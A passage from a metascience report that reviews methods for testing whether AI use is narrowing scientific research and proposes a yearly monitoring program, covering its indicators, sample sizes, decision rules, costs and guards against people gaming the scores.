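If no single field is a good comparison, researchers can combine several, weighting them so that the mixture closely matches the field of interest in earlier years. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) does this for mathematics on arXiv. From January to August 2026, mathematicians posted 47,127 papers, compared with 42,113 in the weighted mixture, a gap of 11.9%. From 2022 to 2025, the annual gap was always under 2% in either direction.

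The key assumption is that the mixture would have kept tracking mathematics if AI hadn't affected mathematics differently from the other fields. Physicists and computer scientists use AI too, so the gap can show only how much more mathematics changed than their fields did. The earlier gaps are small partly because the researchers fitted the mixture to those years. When they fitted it without 2025 to predict that year, it missed by 6.6%, so a gap of 11.9% is large but not overwhelming. They also found that mathematics had the most pronounced break of 15 arXiv archives, which would happen by chance one time in 15. The gap is in the number of papers, but the same method would work for a field's breadth.

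### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event gives some scientists better access to AI than others, regardless of their interests or talent. Researchers can then estimate the effect as

Effect = difference in the outcome / difference in AI use

Suppose a country's ban lowers the share of scientists who use AI by 20 percentage points relative to similar countries, and average novelty is 0.02 standard deviations higher as a result. The estimated effect of AI use is 0.02 / −0.20, or −0.1 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if the ban changes AI use and affects novelty in no other way.

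Real bans haven't been very useful for isolating the effect of AI. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but only for about four weeks, far less time than most research takes. Elsewhere, bans may not reduce use at all. In a 2024 study cited by Kusumegi and colleagues, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy found that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it.

The release of ChatGPT is a weaker natural experiment because it reached most of the world at once. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025) uses the release to study how writing style affects citations, but acknowledges that this "instrument is not clean". Anything else that changed citations after 2022 would count as part of the effect.

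Specialized tools are more promising, because they matter a lot to some fields and hardly at all to others. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) used the release of AlphaFold to examine whether structural biologists worked more with computer scientists. Trends before the release were largely parallel, and the effect weakened from 2022 to 2024, perhaps because easier versions of the tool reduced the need for expert help. The paper measured only collaboration, but the same approach could show whether AlphaFold narrowed the range of proteins that biologists study.

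In their study of Microsoft's Kinect, Furman and Teodoridis measured research diversity after a shock of this kind and found that diversity increased. In the closest equivalent for LLMs, Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with people who reached it through Google, before and after Bing added a chatbot. The comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which would be wrong if the chatbot attracted a different kind of reader to Bing. The comparison also concerns what people read, and nobody seems to have used a shock to test whether LLMs narrow the range of research that a field publishes.

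### Randomized access

If researchers decide at random who gets an AI tool, the two groups should be alike on average in talent, ambition and everything else. The effect is then simply

Effect = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran an experiment of this kind with 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. For about half the preprints, they emailed the authors a link to LLM feedback on their paper. They sent the other authors nothing. In the following month, the papers in the first group had 12.55% more revisions, an increase of only 0.005 revisions per paper. The feedback also seems to have encouraged LLM use. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of it, the estimated share of LLM text in their abstracts over the next year was 15.0% in the feedback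 group and 14.2% in the control group. Detectors of LLM text make mistakes, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups.

The experiment didn't measure novelty or breadth. Wang and colleagues could still calculate them for the papers they collected, but a difference of 0.8 percentage points in LLM text is probably too small to produce a detectable effect on either. Even if going from no LLM text to all LLM text lowered an author's novelty by one standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.008 standard deviations. With all 45,466 authors they contacted, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size.

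A stronger experiment would change habits more. AI companies already give some academics free access to their best models, and if they have more applicants than places, they could choose by lottery. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) offers a way to measure the result. Its participants brainstormed story ideas before any of them received AI help. The researchers then compared how similar the finished stories were within each group, and subtracted any difference in similarity between the groups that already existed in these early outlines.

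### Why researchers must compare fields

All these comparisons between scientists assume that one person's AI use doesn't affect anyone else's research. Scientists read one another's papers, compete for the same grants and avoid being scooped, so this assumption is rarely true.

Suppose 100 ecologists study 100 different topics, and an experiment gives half of them an AI tool that steers its users toward the same ten topics. The measured effect depends on how the other half respond.

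| Response of the ecologists without the tool | Topics covered with the tool | Topics covered without it | Topics the field covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the crowd | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| They keep their own topics | 10 | 50 | Up to 60 |

The experiment shows no difference between the groups in the first row, although the field has lost 90 topics. In the second row, it shows a large difference, although the field still covers most of the topics it did before. Randomization can't fix this, because the ecologists without the tool no longer show what would have happened if nobody had it.

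Scoring papers one at a time also misses the problem because an idea can suit the person who receives it and still duplicate someone else's. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku proposed one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers. Four of them received an idea that was also proposed to someone else. The proposals still fit their intended recipients better than they fit other researchers, with average scores of 0.765 and 0.594.

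The effect may also grow with the number of users. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study by Moon and colleagues in which each additional AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than each additional human-written one, and the gap widened as the collection grew. If the same is true of research ideas, an experiment with a few dozen scientists will underestimate the effect of a whole field using the same models.

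Individual scientists may be broadening their work at the same time. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) links the spread of LLMs to scientists exploring more fields, in a sample of mostly biomedical researchers. The literature as a whole could still become narrower, as with the ten biologists who all changed topics.

To measure collective narrowing, researchers need to give each field or subfield a single breadth score and compare the scores. An experiment could offer an AI tool to everyone in 20 randomly chosen subfields and to nobody in 20 others. Observational studies can instead compare fields by how heavily they use AI. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) does this for 83 subfields, using each one's share of AI-related papers from 2010 to 2018 to measure its exposure to later AI. These shares predate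 ChatGPT, so later changes in the subfields can't have influenced them. In a separate analysis, the study extends the earlier trends of six broad fields to 2023–2025 and looks for departures from them. It also repeats the procedure with false starting dates in 2017, 2019 and 2020 to check whether it finds breaks where there shouldn't be any.

The study's design suits the question, but it measures the breadth of topics within single papers, which can rise even as the papers in a field become more alike. It would be better to apply the design to the entropy of each subfield, though this would require many more papers than the study's minimum of 15 per subfield after 2022. The pandemic also complicates this study, because the choice between a straight and a curved trend depended on how well each predicted the values for 2019 to 2022.

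Comparing fields also leaves researchers with far fewer data points, because millions of papers are grouped into 83 subfields or six fields. Six fields would all move in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time. The comparison doesn't remove spillovers entirely, either. If AI attracts ecologists to protein research, ecology may narrow because people have left, even if nobody who remains uses AI. Ecology would then be a poor comparison for biochemistry. Fields that rarely exchange people or ideas make better comparisons, but they tend to differ more in other ways.

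## A design for continuous monitoring

Most of the evidence so far comes from one-off studies. Each team chose its own database, indicators and definition of AI use, and nobody is responsible for repeating the work. A research funder or statistical office could repeat the measurements regularly, as statistical offices already do for prices and unemployment. The program described here is this report's own proposal, as are any figures without a named source.

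### What already exists

Some of what continuous monitoring needs already exists. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot...*, describes the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a competition backed by British research funders. More than 41,000 experts assessed the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams built tools to predict their ratings. A team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won £300,000 to develop LENS, an AI system that examines a paper's full text and references. The ratings are a very good starting point, but a single round can't show a trend.

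Google's tracking study is meant to continue, but it follows what people do with AI, not what they publish. Bekkerman and colleagues present their analysis of 2.5 million papers as a foundation for monitoring science. The analysis has a long baseline but no measure of which papers or subfields used AI. A monitoring program would mostly need to combine these efforts and keep them running.

### Questions fixed in advance

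Before collecting any data, the program should publish the questions it will answer:

- Do new papers differ less from earlier work than the trend from 2015 to 2022 would predict?
- Do equal numbers of papers cover fewer topics?
- Do fewer papers receive most of the citations?
- Do papers displace earlier work less?
- Are any of these changes larger in subfields where AI use grew faster?

Researchers who choose their methods after seeing the data can pick the ones that support the conclusion they want. In the raw averages of *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, AI papers scored higher than other papers for unusual combinations of sources (0.218 versus 0.096) but lower for new phrases (0.206 versus 0.224). A team that picked one indicator after seeing these averages could report that AI papers were more novel or that they were less novel.

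The monitoring plan should also define in advance how large a change would matter. The dispute over disruption scores might have been shorter if Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) and their critics had first agreed on what counts as a small decline.

### Frozen copies of the database

OpenAlex is the best main source because anyone can check results based on it, whereas the Web of Science license has kept outsiders from settling part of the dispute over disruption. But OpenAlex keeps changing. OpenAlex said its November 2025 rewrite added 190 million works, and the tool it offered for comparing the old and new data has since gone offline.

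Haupka compared copies of the database from September 2025 and February 2026. The number of journal articles dated 2024 had risen by 3.2%, while the number dated 2018 had hardly changed. Anyone who compared the 2018 figure from the old copy with the 2024 figure from the new one would see growth that came partly from the update.

The program should therefore save a full copy of OpenAlex every April and use it to recalculate the whole series from 2015 onward. It should never combine results from different copies in one series. Publishing the old and new results for the same years side by side would show how much changes to the database had altered them. Storage is not an obstacle, since OpenAlex lists a full copy at about 330 GB compressed and 1.6 TB unpacked.

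### Research articles with audited references

The sample should include only research articles, because editorials and book records caused much of the trouble in the disruption dispute. The articles' references also need checking. *OpenAlex*, the review of the database, reports that the database had 586 million references for a set of records, while Web of Science had 725 million for the same set. OpenAlex has fewer partly because it drops references to works it doesn't index.

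Where the full text is open, software can count the references in each article and compare the number with the database record. Staff should also check 100 articles by hand in each field every year. They can restore missing references from the full text, or leave the article out of the citation indicators if that isn't possible. The main results should leave out papers with no recorded references, as Holst and colleagues recommend, but a second version should include those confirmed to cite nothing.

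Exclusion skews the sample, because the gaps that Zhou and colleagues found in OpenAlex are largest for less prestigious institutions and journals and for poorer countries. Without a correction, the program would mostly monitor science in rich countries, so the remaining articles need weights that restore each group's share.

### Samples of equal size

Each year, the program would draw 1,000 articles at random from each of 200 subfields, 20 in each of ten broad fields. Drawing the same number every year keeps a growing literature from looking broader just because it is larger. The program should merge small subfields before it starts so that each has enough articles every year. Doron-Arad and Mossel had to drop cybersecurity and Alzheimer's disease from their study because they couldn't find enough eligible papers for every year.

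Quotas for each subfield would hide one kind of narrowing. If half of all ecologists moved to protein research, the program would still draw 1,000 articles from every subfield, so its sample would not show the shift. To measure the breadth of a whole field, the program needs a separate random sample of 20,000 articles from that field, drawn without quotas.

### The indicator panel

The panel has two indicators for each of the four claims. The delay runs from the end of the year in which the papers appeared.

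| Claim | Indicator | Window | Delay | Main known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Distance to the closest match among 3,000 earlier papers | Previous five years | 4 months | AI editing makes wording more alike |
| Novelty | Rare pairs of cited journals | None | 4 months | Longer reference lists raise it |
| Breadth | Topic entropy | None | 4 months | Depends on how the database divides topics |
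| Breadth | Mean pairwise distance between papers' scientific terms | None | 4 months | Standard statements in articles lower it |
| Citation concentration | Share of the year's references that go to the most-cited 1% of papers | References made that year | 4 months | Rises if the database loses references to obscure works |
| Citation concentration | Gini coefficient of new papers | Two years | 2 years, 4 months | Depends on average citations and on uncited papers |
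| Disruption | Original index | Five years | 5 years, 4 months | Longer reference lists lower it |
| Disruption | DI5 | Five years | 5 years, 4 months | Longer reference lists lower it, though one popular reference matters less |

The design leaves out knowledge extent because a single misfiled paper can change it. The program could still calculate it for comparison with the study by Hao and colleagues.

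The best evidence for using more than one indicator comes from Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*. They asked authors to describe what was new in 2,226 of their own papers, then tested seven indicators against the answers. No indicator captured every kind of novelty, and some worked in only a few disciplines. When a paper's distance from earlier papers was one standard deviation higher, the odds that its author called it novel were 33% higher. When the rarity of its journal pairs was one standard deviation higher, the increase was 17% using a formula by Lee and colleagues and a statistically insignificant 6% using one by Uzzi and colleagues, so the panel should use Lee's formula.

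Authors are not neutral judges of their own work, and only 9.3% of those invited replied. The links are also too weak for judging single papers. But averaging over thousands of papers cancels much of the error, and Shibayama and colleagues recommend using the indicators this way.

### Early and late signals

The first five indicators in the table are early signals that would be ready in the spring after publication, along with the average length, age and popularity of reference lists. The last three depend on later citations, so papers from 2026 won't have complete disruption scores until 2032.

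Waiting for later data seems to add little when measuring novelty. Shibayama and colleagues found that indicators based on later citations or reuse detected novelty no better than those available at publication. Disruption is a separate property, and early signals can substitute for disruption scores only if they predict them. The program can test this on older papers by checking whether subfields where text similarity rose between 2015 and 2018 had lower disruption scores five years later. If they didn't, a rise in similarity in 2027 would be no reason to expect a fall in disruption.

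Each year, staff should also have current models polish 10,000 abstracts written before 2022 and rescore them to see how much AI editing alone changes the early text indicators. The program can then subtract an estimate of this effect from the trend, based on how much AI editing each subfield appears to do.

### Measuring AI use

Labels on individual papers work poorly once most authors use AI, so the program should estimate how much researchers in each subfield use it. The program can estimate AI help with writing from marker words and the share of machine-like text. It can estimate the use of AI as a research method with a classifier run on titles and abstracts.

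Each year, staff should update the marker words and rescore earlier years. Abstracts are probably enough where full texts aren't openly available. Bekkerman and colleagues found that between 2015 and 2025, words favored by AI became 128% more common in the abstracts of arXiv papers and 131% more common in the rest of the text.

Text methods miss most help with ideas, so a yearly survey could ask each sampled paper's authors whether AI suggested the question, found literature, wrote code or edited the text, and what they would have studied without AI. This would link AI use to published work, which the company studies can't do.

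If the response rate were also 9.3%, the program would need about 43,000 invitations to get 4,000 answers. That is 400 answers per field but only 20 per subfield, so subfield estimates would have to combine three years of surveys. People who use AI a lot may be more willing to answer. The program would already have indicator scores for everyone it invited, so it could at least check whether respondents' papers had unusual scores.

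### Yearly expert ratings

An indicator can stop working without anyone noticing. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances* (2026) acknowledges that its scores don't fully agree with peer judgments, and this agreement could weaken as AI changes how people write. Each year, three experts should therefore rate each paper in a sample of 2,000 without seeing its authors, journal, citations or indicator scores.

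Experts can't easily judge how novel a 2016 paper was at the time because they know what came afterward, so they should compare only recent papers from the same field and year. Statisticians can then check whether the correlation between the experts' ratings and each indicator stays the same from year to year. With about 1,400 rated papers a year, the statisticians would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2. Sampling another 600 a year would allow for papers that too few experts rate. Results for single fields would need several years of ratings.

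Ratings of novelty are easily mixed up with ratings of quality. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) studied papers that referees at a machine-learning conference had agreed were either very novel or not novel at all. For technical novelty, the rating matched the decision to accept or reject the paper 93.5% of the time. One AI tool's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, but the correlation nearly disappeared among accepted papers, apparently because the tool had learned to recognize good papers rather than novel ones. The program's experts should rate rigor and clarity separately from novelty, so that statisticians can compare novelty among papers of similar quality.

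Liu and Zhai also developed tests that need no human ratings. They added a copy of a paper to the earlier literature and checked whether the paper's novelty score fell, as it should. Methods based on the closest embedding passed this test almost perfectly, even when the copy was a paraphrase. When Liu and Zhai instead scattered a quarter of the paper's claims among different earlier papers, one such method gave a lower score for only 66% of papers. The panel's closest-match indicator probably has the same weakness, so the program should run both tests every year.

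LENS might eventually replace some of the human ratings, since it came closest to the experts in the competition. But Bao and colleagues left open whether AI judges favor AI ideas. Until someone tests LENS for this bias, it shouldn't be the main measure of whether AI is changing novelty.

### How many papers the program needs

Suppose the program wants to compare the average novelty of two groups of papers and detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A fall of this size would move a typical paper from the 50th percentile to the 48th. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of papers in each group is

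n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many papers.

The formula assumes that papers are independent, but papers by the same author or team tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (papers per team − 1) × correlation within teams

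If each team has three papers in the sample and their scores correlate at 0.2, the factor is 1.4. The table shows how this and other complications change the total.

| Situation | Papers needed per group |
|---|---|
| Independent papers, 5% level | 6,300 |
| Three papers per team, correlation of 0.2 | 8,800 |
| Independent papers, 1% level | 9,300 |
| Errors in detecting AI use hide 55% of the real difference | 31,000 |

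The last row uses the earlier example of a detector applied when 89% of papers use AI. This row gives another reason to compare subfields instead of sorting individual papers by whether they used AI. With 20,000 articles per field, the program could split a field into two groups of 10,000, which is enough for any of the first three rows.

Linking a change to AI is a harder problem. The program would compare the 100 subfields where AI use grew most with the other 100, counting each subfield as one observation. By the same formula, this comparison can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 of the usual standard deviation between subfields. Collecting ten times as many papers would make each subfield's score more precise but wouldn't solve the problem, because there would still be only 200 subfields.

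### Decision rules

With enough data, even trivial changes become statistically significant. When Bekkerman and colleagues analyzed 5.5 million distances between pairs of papers, they found a significant change in trend in every discipline in 2022, but also in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The rules therefore need a margin, the smallest change that counts.

The margin would be 0.05 standard deviations for novelty and disruption. For breadth, it would be a quarter of the decline in computer science's breadth from 2015 to 2025, the best-established case of a field narrowing. For citation concentration, it would be 0.01 on the Gini coefficient and one percentage point in the share of references going to the top 1%. These margins are judgments, and a different committee might reasonably choose others, as long as it does so before seeing the data.

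A decline is clear if the whole 99% confidence interval lies beyond the margin. The data rule out a meaningful decline if the whole interval falls short of the margin. If the interval includes the margin, the result is unclear.

For example, topic diversity in computer science fell by 0.016 over the decade on Bekkerman and colleagues' measure, so the margin would be 0.004. Their data for the health sciences favored a faster decline after 2022, but by 2025 the data ruled out an extra fall of more than 0.003. Any extra decline would therefore be too small to count. In the life sciences, the data couldn't rule out an extra fall of 0.0044, which is above the margin, so the result would be unclear.

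The program would apply the rules below to each of the four claims separately. "Narrowing" here means a change for the worse, such as lower novelty or more concentrated citations.

| Verdict | Change from the trend of 2015–2022 | Extra change where AI use grew most |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing caused by AI | Clear decline | Clear decline |
| Narrowing from other causes | Clear decline | Meaningful decline ruled out |
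| No narrowing | Meaningful decline ruled out | Meaningful decline ruled out |
| Undecided | Any other combination | Any other combination |

Several conditions apply to every verdict except "undecided":

- Both indicators for the claim agree.
- The result is the same with the text-based and survey-based measures of AI use.
- The result remains after correcting for AI editing and the length of reference lists.
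- AI use grew by at least 20 percentage points more in one group of subfields than in the other.
- The placebo test finds no meaningful difference.

The condition about growth in AI use matters most for the verdict of "other causes". If every subfield had adopted AI equally, AI could have narrowed all of them by the same amount, and comparing subfields would not reveal the effect.

Even a verdict of "caused by AI" depends on the assumption of parallel trends. A funder could provide stronger evidence by running the experiment suggested earlier, with randomly chosen subfields.

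#### Placebo tests

The placebo test would repeat the comparison between subfields using only data up to 2021, as if AI use had taken off in 2018, 2019 or 2020. If the subfields that later adopted AI were already narrowing faster, LLMs can't have caused that difference. Fields where AI was already a common research method, such as computer science, need a separate analysis with an earlier starting date.

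Bekkerman and colleagues ran 25 placebo tests on yearly averages, with false break years from 2017 to 2021, and none showed a significant change. This is reassuring but not very strong evidence. Each test used only 11 yearly averages, and the data ran to 2025, so real changes after 2022 could have affected the results.

### An invented year of results

Suppose the program publishes a report in 2028 on papers up to 2027. The numbers below are invented and are in units of the margin, so −1 is the smallest decline that counts. The brackets contain 99% confidence intervals. To keep the table short, suppose that both indicators for each claim give the same result and that all conditions not shown are met.

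| Claim | Change from earlier trend | Extra change where AI use grew most | Placebo test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | −2.0 (−2.7 to −1.3) | −1.8 (−2.5 to −1.1) | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.7) | Narrowing caused by AI |
| Novelty | −1.9 (−2.5 to −1.3) | −0.2 (−0.8 to 0.4) | 0.0 (−0.6 to 0.6) | Narrowing from other causes |
| Citation concentration | −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.5) | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | No narrowing |
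| Disruption | No complete scores after 2022 | None | None | Undecided |

Breadth fell by twice the margin, and it fell much more where AI use grew most. The placebo test showed no such difference before 2022. If the placebo result had been −1.5 instead of 0.1, the verdict would have been "undecided", because the subfields that adopted AI would already have been narrowing faster than the others before 2022.

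Novelty fell by almost as much as breadth, but by about the same amount in both groups of subfields. Only the result for breadth supports blaming AI, though a newspaper could easily report the first two rows together as "AI is making science less novel". The result for disruption is undecided because the latest papers with complete scores appeared in 2022, when ChatGPT had been available for at most a few weeks.

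The 2028 verdicts should be provisional until the next report confirms them, because a single year can determine the result, as it did for the health sciences in Bekkerman and colleagues' data.

### Revisions and corrections

This program should routinely revise its past figures, as statistical offices do for economic growth. Each report would show the old and new values for every year and whether the database, the methods or an error caused the change. Author records will need particular care. OpenAlex planned an early 2026 rewrite of the system that decides which papers belong to the same person, and such a change could alter self-citation rates and the estimated correlation within teams.

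The program also needs to correct errors faster than journals do. According to VUB, programmers fixed the plotting bug behind the missing disruption scores within months, but the critique took almost three years to be published. The program should publish its code, sample and scores with every report, and answer credible criticism publicly within 60 days.

### Cost

The monitoring would cost roughly $1.45 million a year. Six staff at $150,000 each would cost $900,000. Three ratings for each of 2,000 papers, at $50 per rating, would cost $300,000. The survey might cost $150,000, and data, storage and computing another $100,000. A paid OpenAlex membership, at $5,000 or $20,000 a year, would be a small part of the total.

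People are the main expense, so a funder with less money could save by having papers rated only every second year. That would be better than dropping the ratings, because without any ratings nobody could tell whether the indicators still worked. The ratings from the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge could also serve as the first year's data, if the organizers share them.

### Access to company data

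Usage data from AI companies could give the program its earliest signal. Companies would need to share only monthly counts of scientific requests by subfield and task, such as proposing questions, searching the literature or editing text. They wouldn't share users' conversations, and they would leave out small groups to protect privacy. Codreanu and colleagues already sort Google's data with a list of scientific tasks that covers OpenAlex's subfields, so other companies could use the same categories.

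Companies could also measure how similar their models' suggestions are across users in the same subfield, which no outsider can do. The program could supply the code, and the companies could run it on their own servers and return only the results. If 100 ecologists asked for research ideas and received variations on the same five, that would be a warning years before the papers came out.

Funders pay for many of the AI tools that scientists use, so they could make sharing these statistics a condition of their contracts. The verdicts still shouldn't depend on company data, because a company might stop sharing it, change how it sorts requests, or have a commercial interest in the result.

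### Published scores as targets

Once people benefit from a high score, they will look for ways to raise it. Doron-Arad and Mossel warn that rewarding textual distinctiveness "would reward unusual wording over genuine insight". An author could ask a chatbot to rephrase a familiar idea until it no longer resembled earlier papers, or create rare pairs by adding a reference to a journal from a distant field. Leaving out a popular reference could raise a disruption score from 0.01 to 0.15, as in the earlier example, even though the author would be less honest about the paper's sources.

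The program can reduce the temptation to game its measures by publishing averages only for subfields and larger groups, never for authors, journals or universities. Funders should also promise not to use the results to divide money between subfields. Otherwise, researchers could make their subfield look broader just by renaming its topics.

The program can't control how others use the same indicators, though. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances* suggests that search engines let researchers sort papers by novelty, which would give every author a reason to chase a higher score. The organizers of the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge plan a toolkit for funders and evaluators. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* lists perverse incentives and fairness among the risks its policy workshops will examine.

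Some gaming is therefore likely, and the program needs a way to detect it. It could keep one embedding model private and compare its novelty scores with the public ones. If the public scores rose while the private scores and the experts' ratings of the same papers stayed flat, authors would probably have learned to raise their public scores without doing more novel work. The program should then replace the public model and recalculate the series back to 2015.
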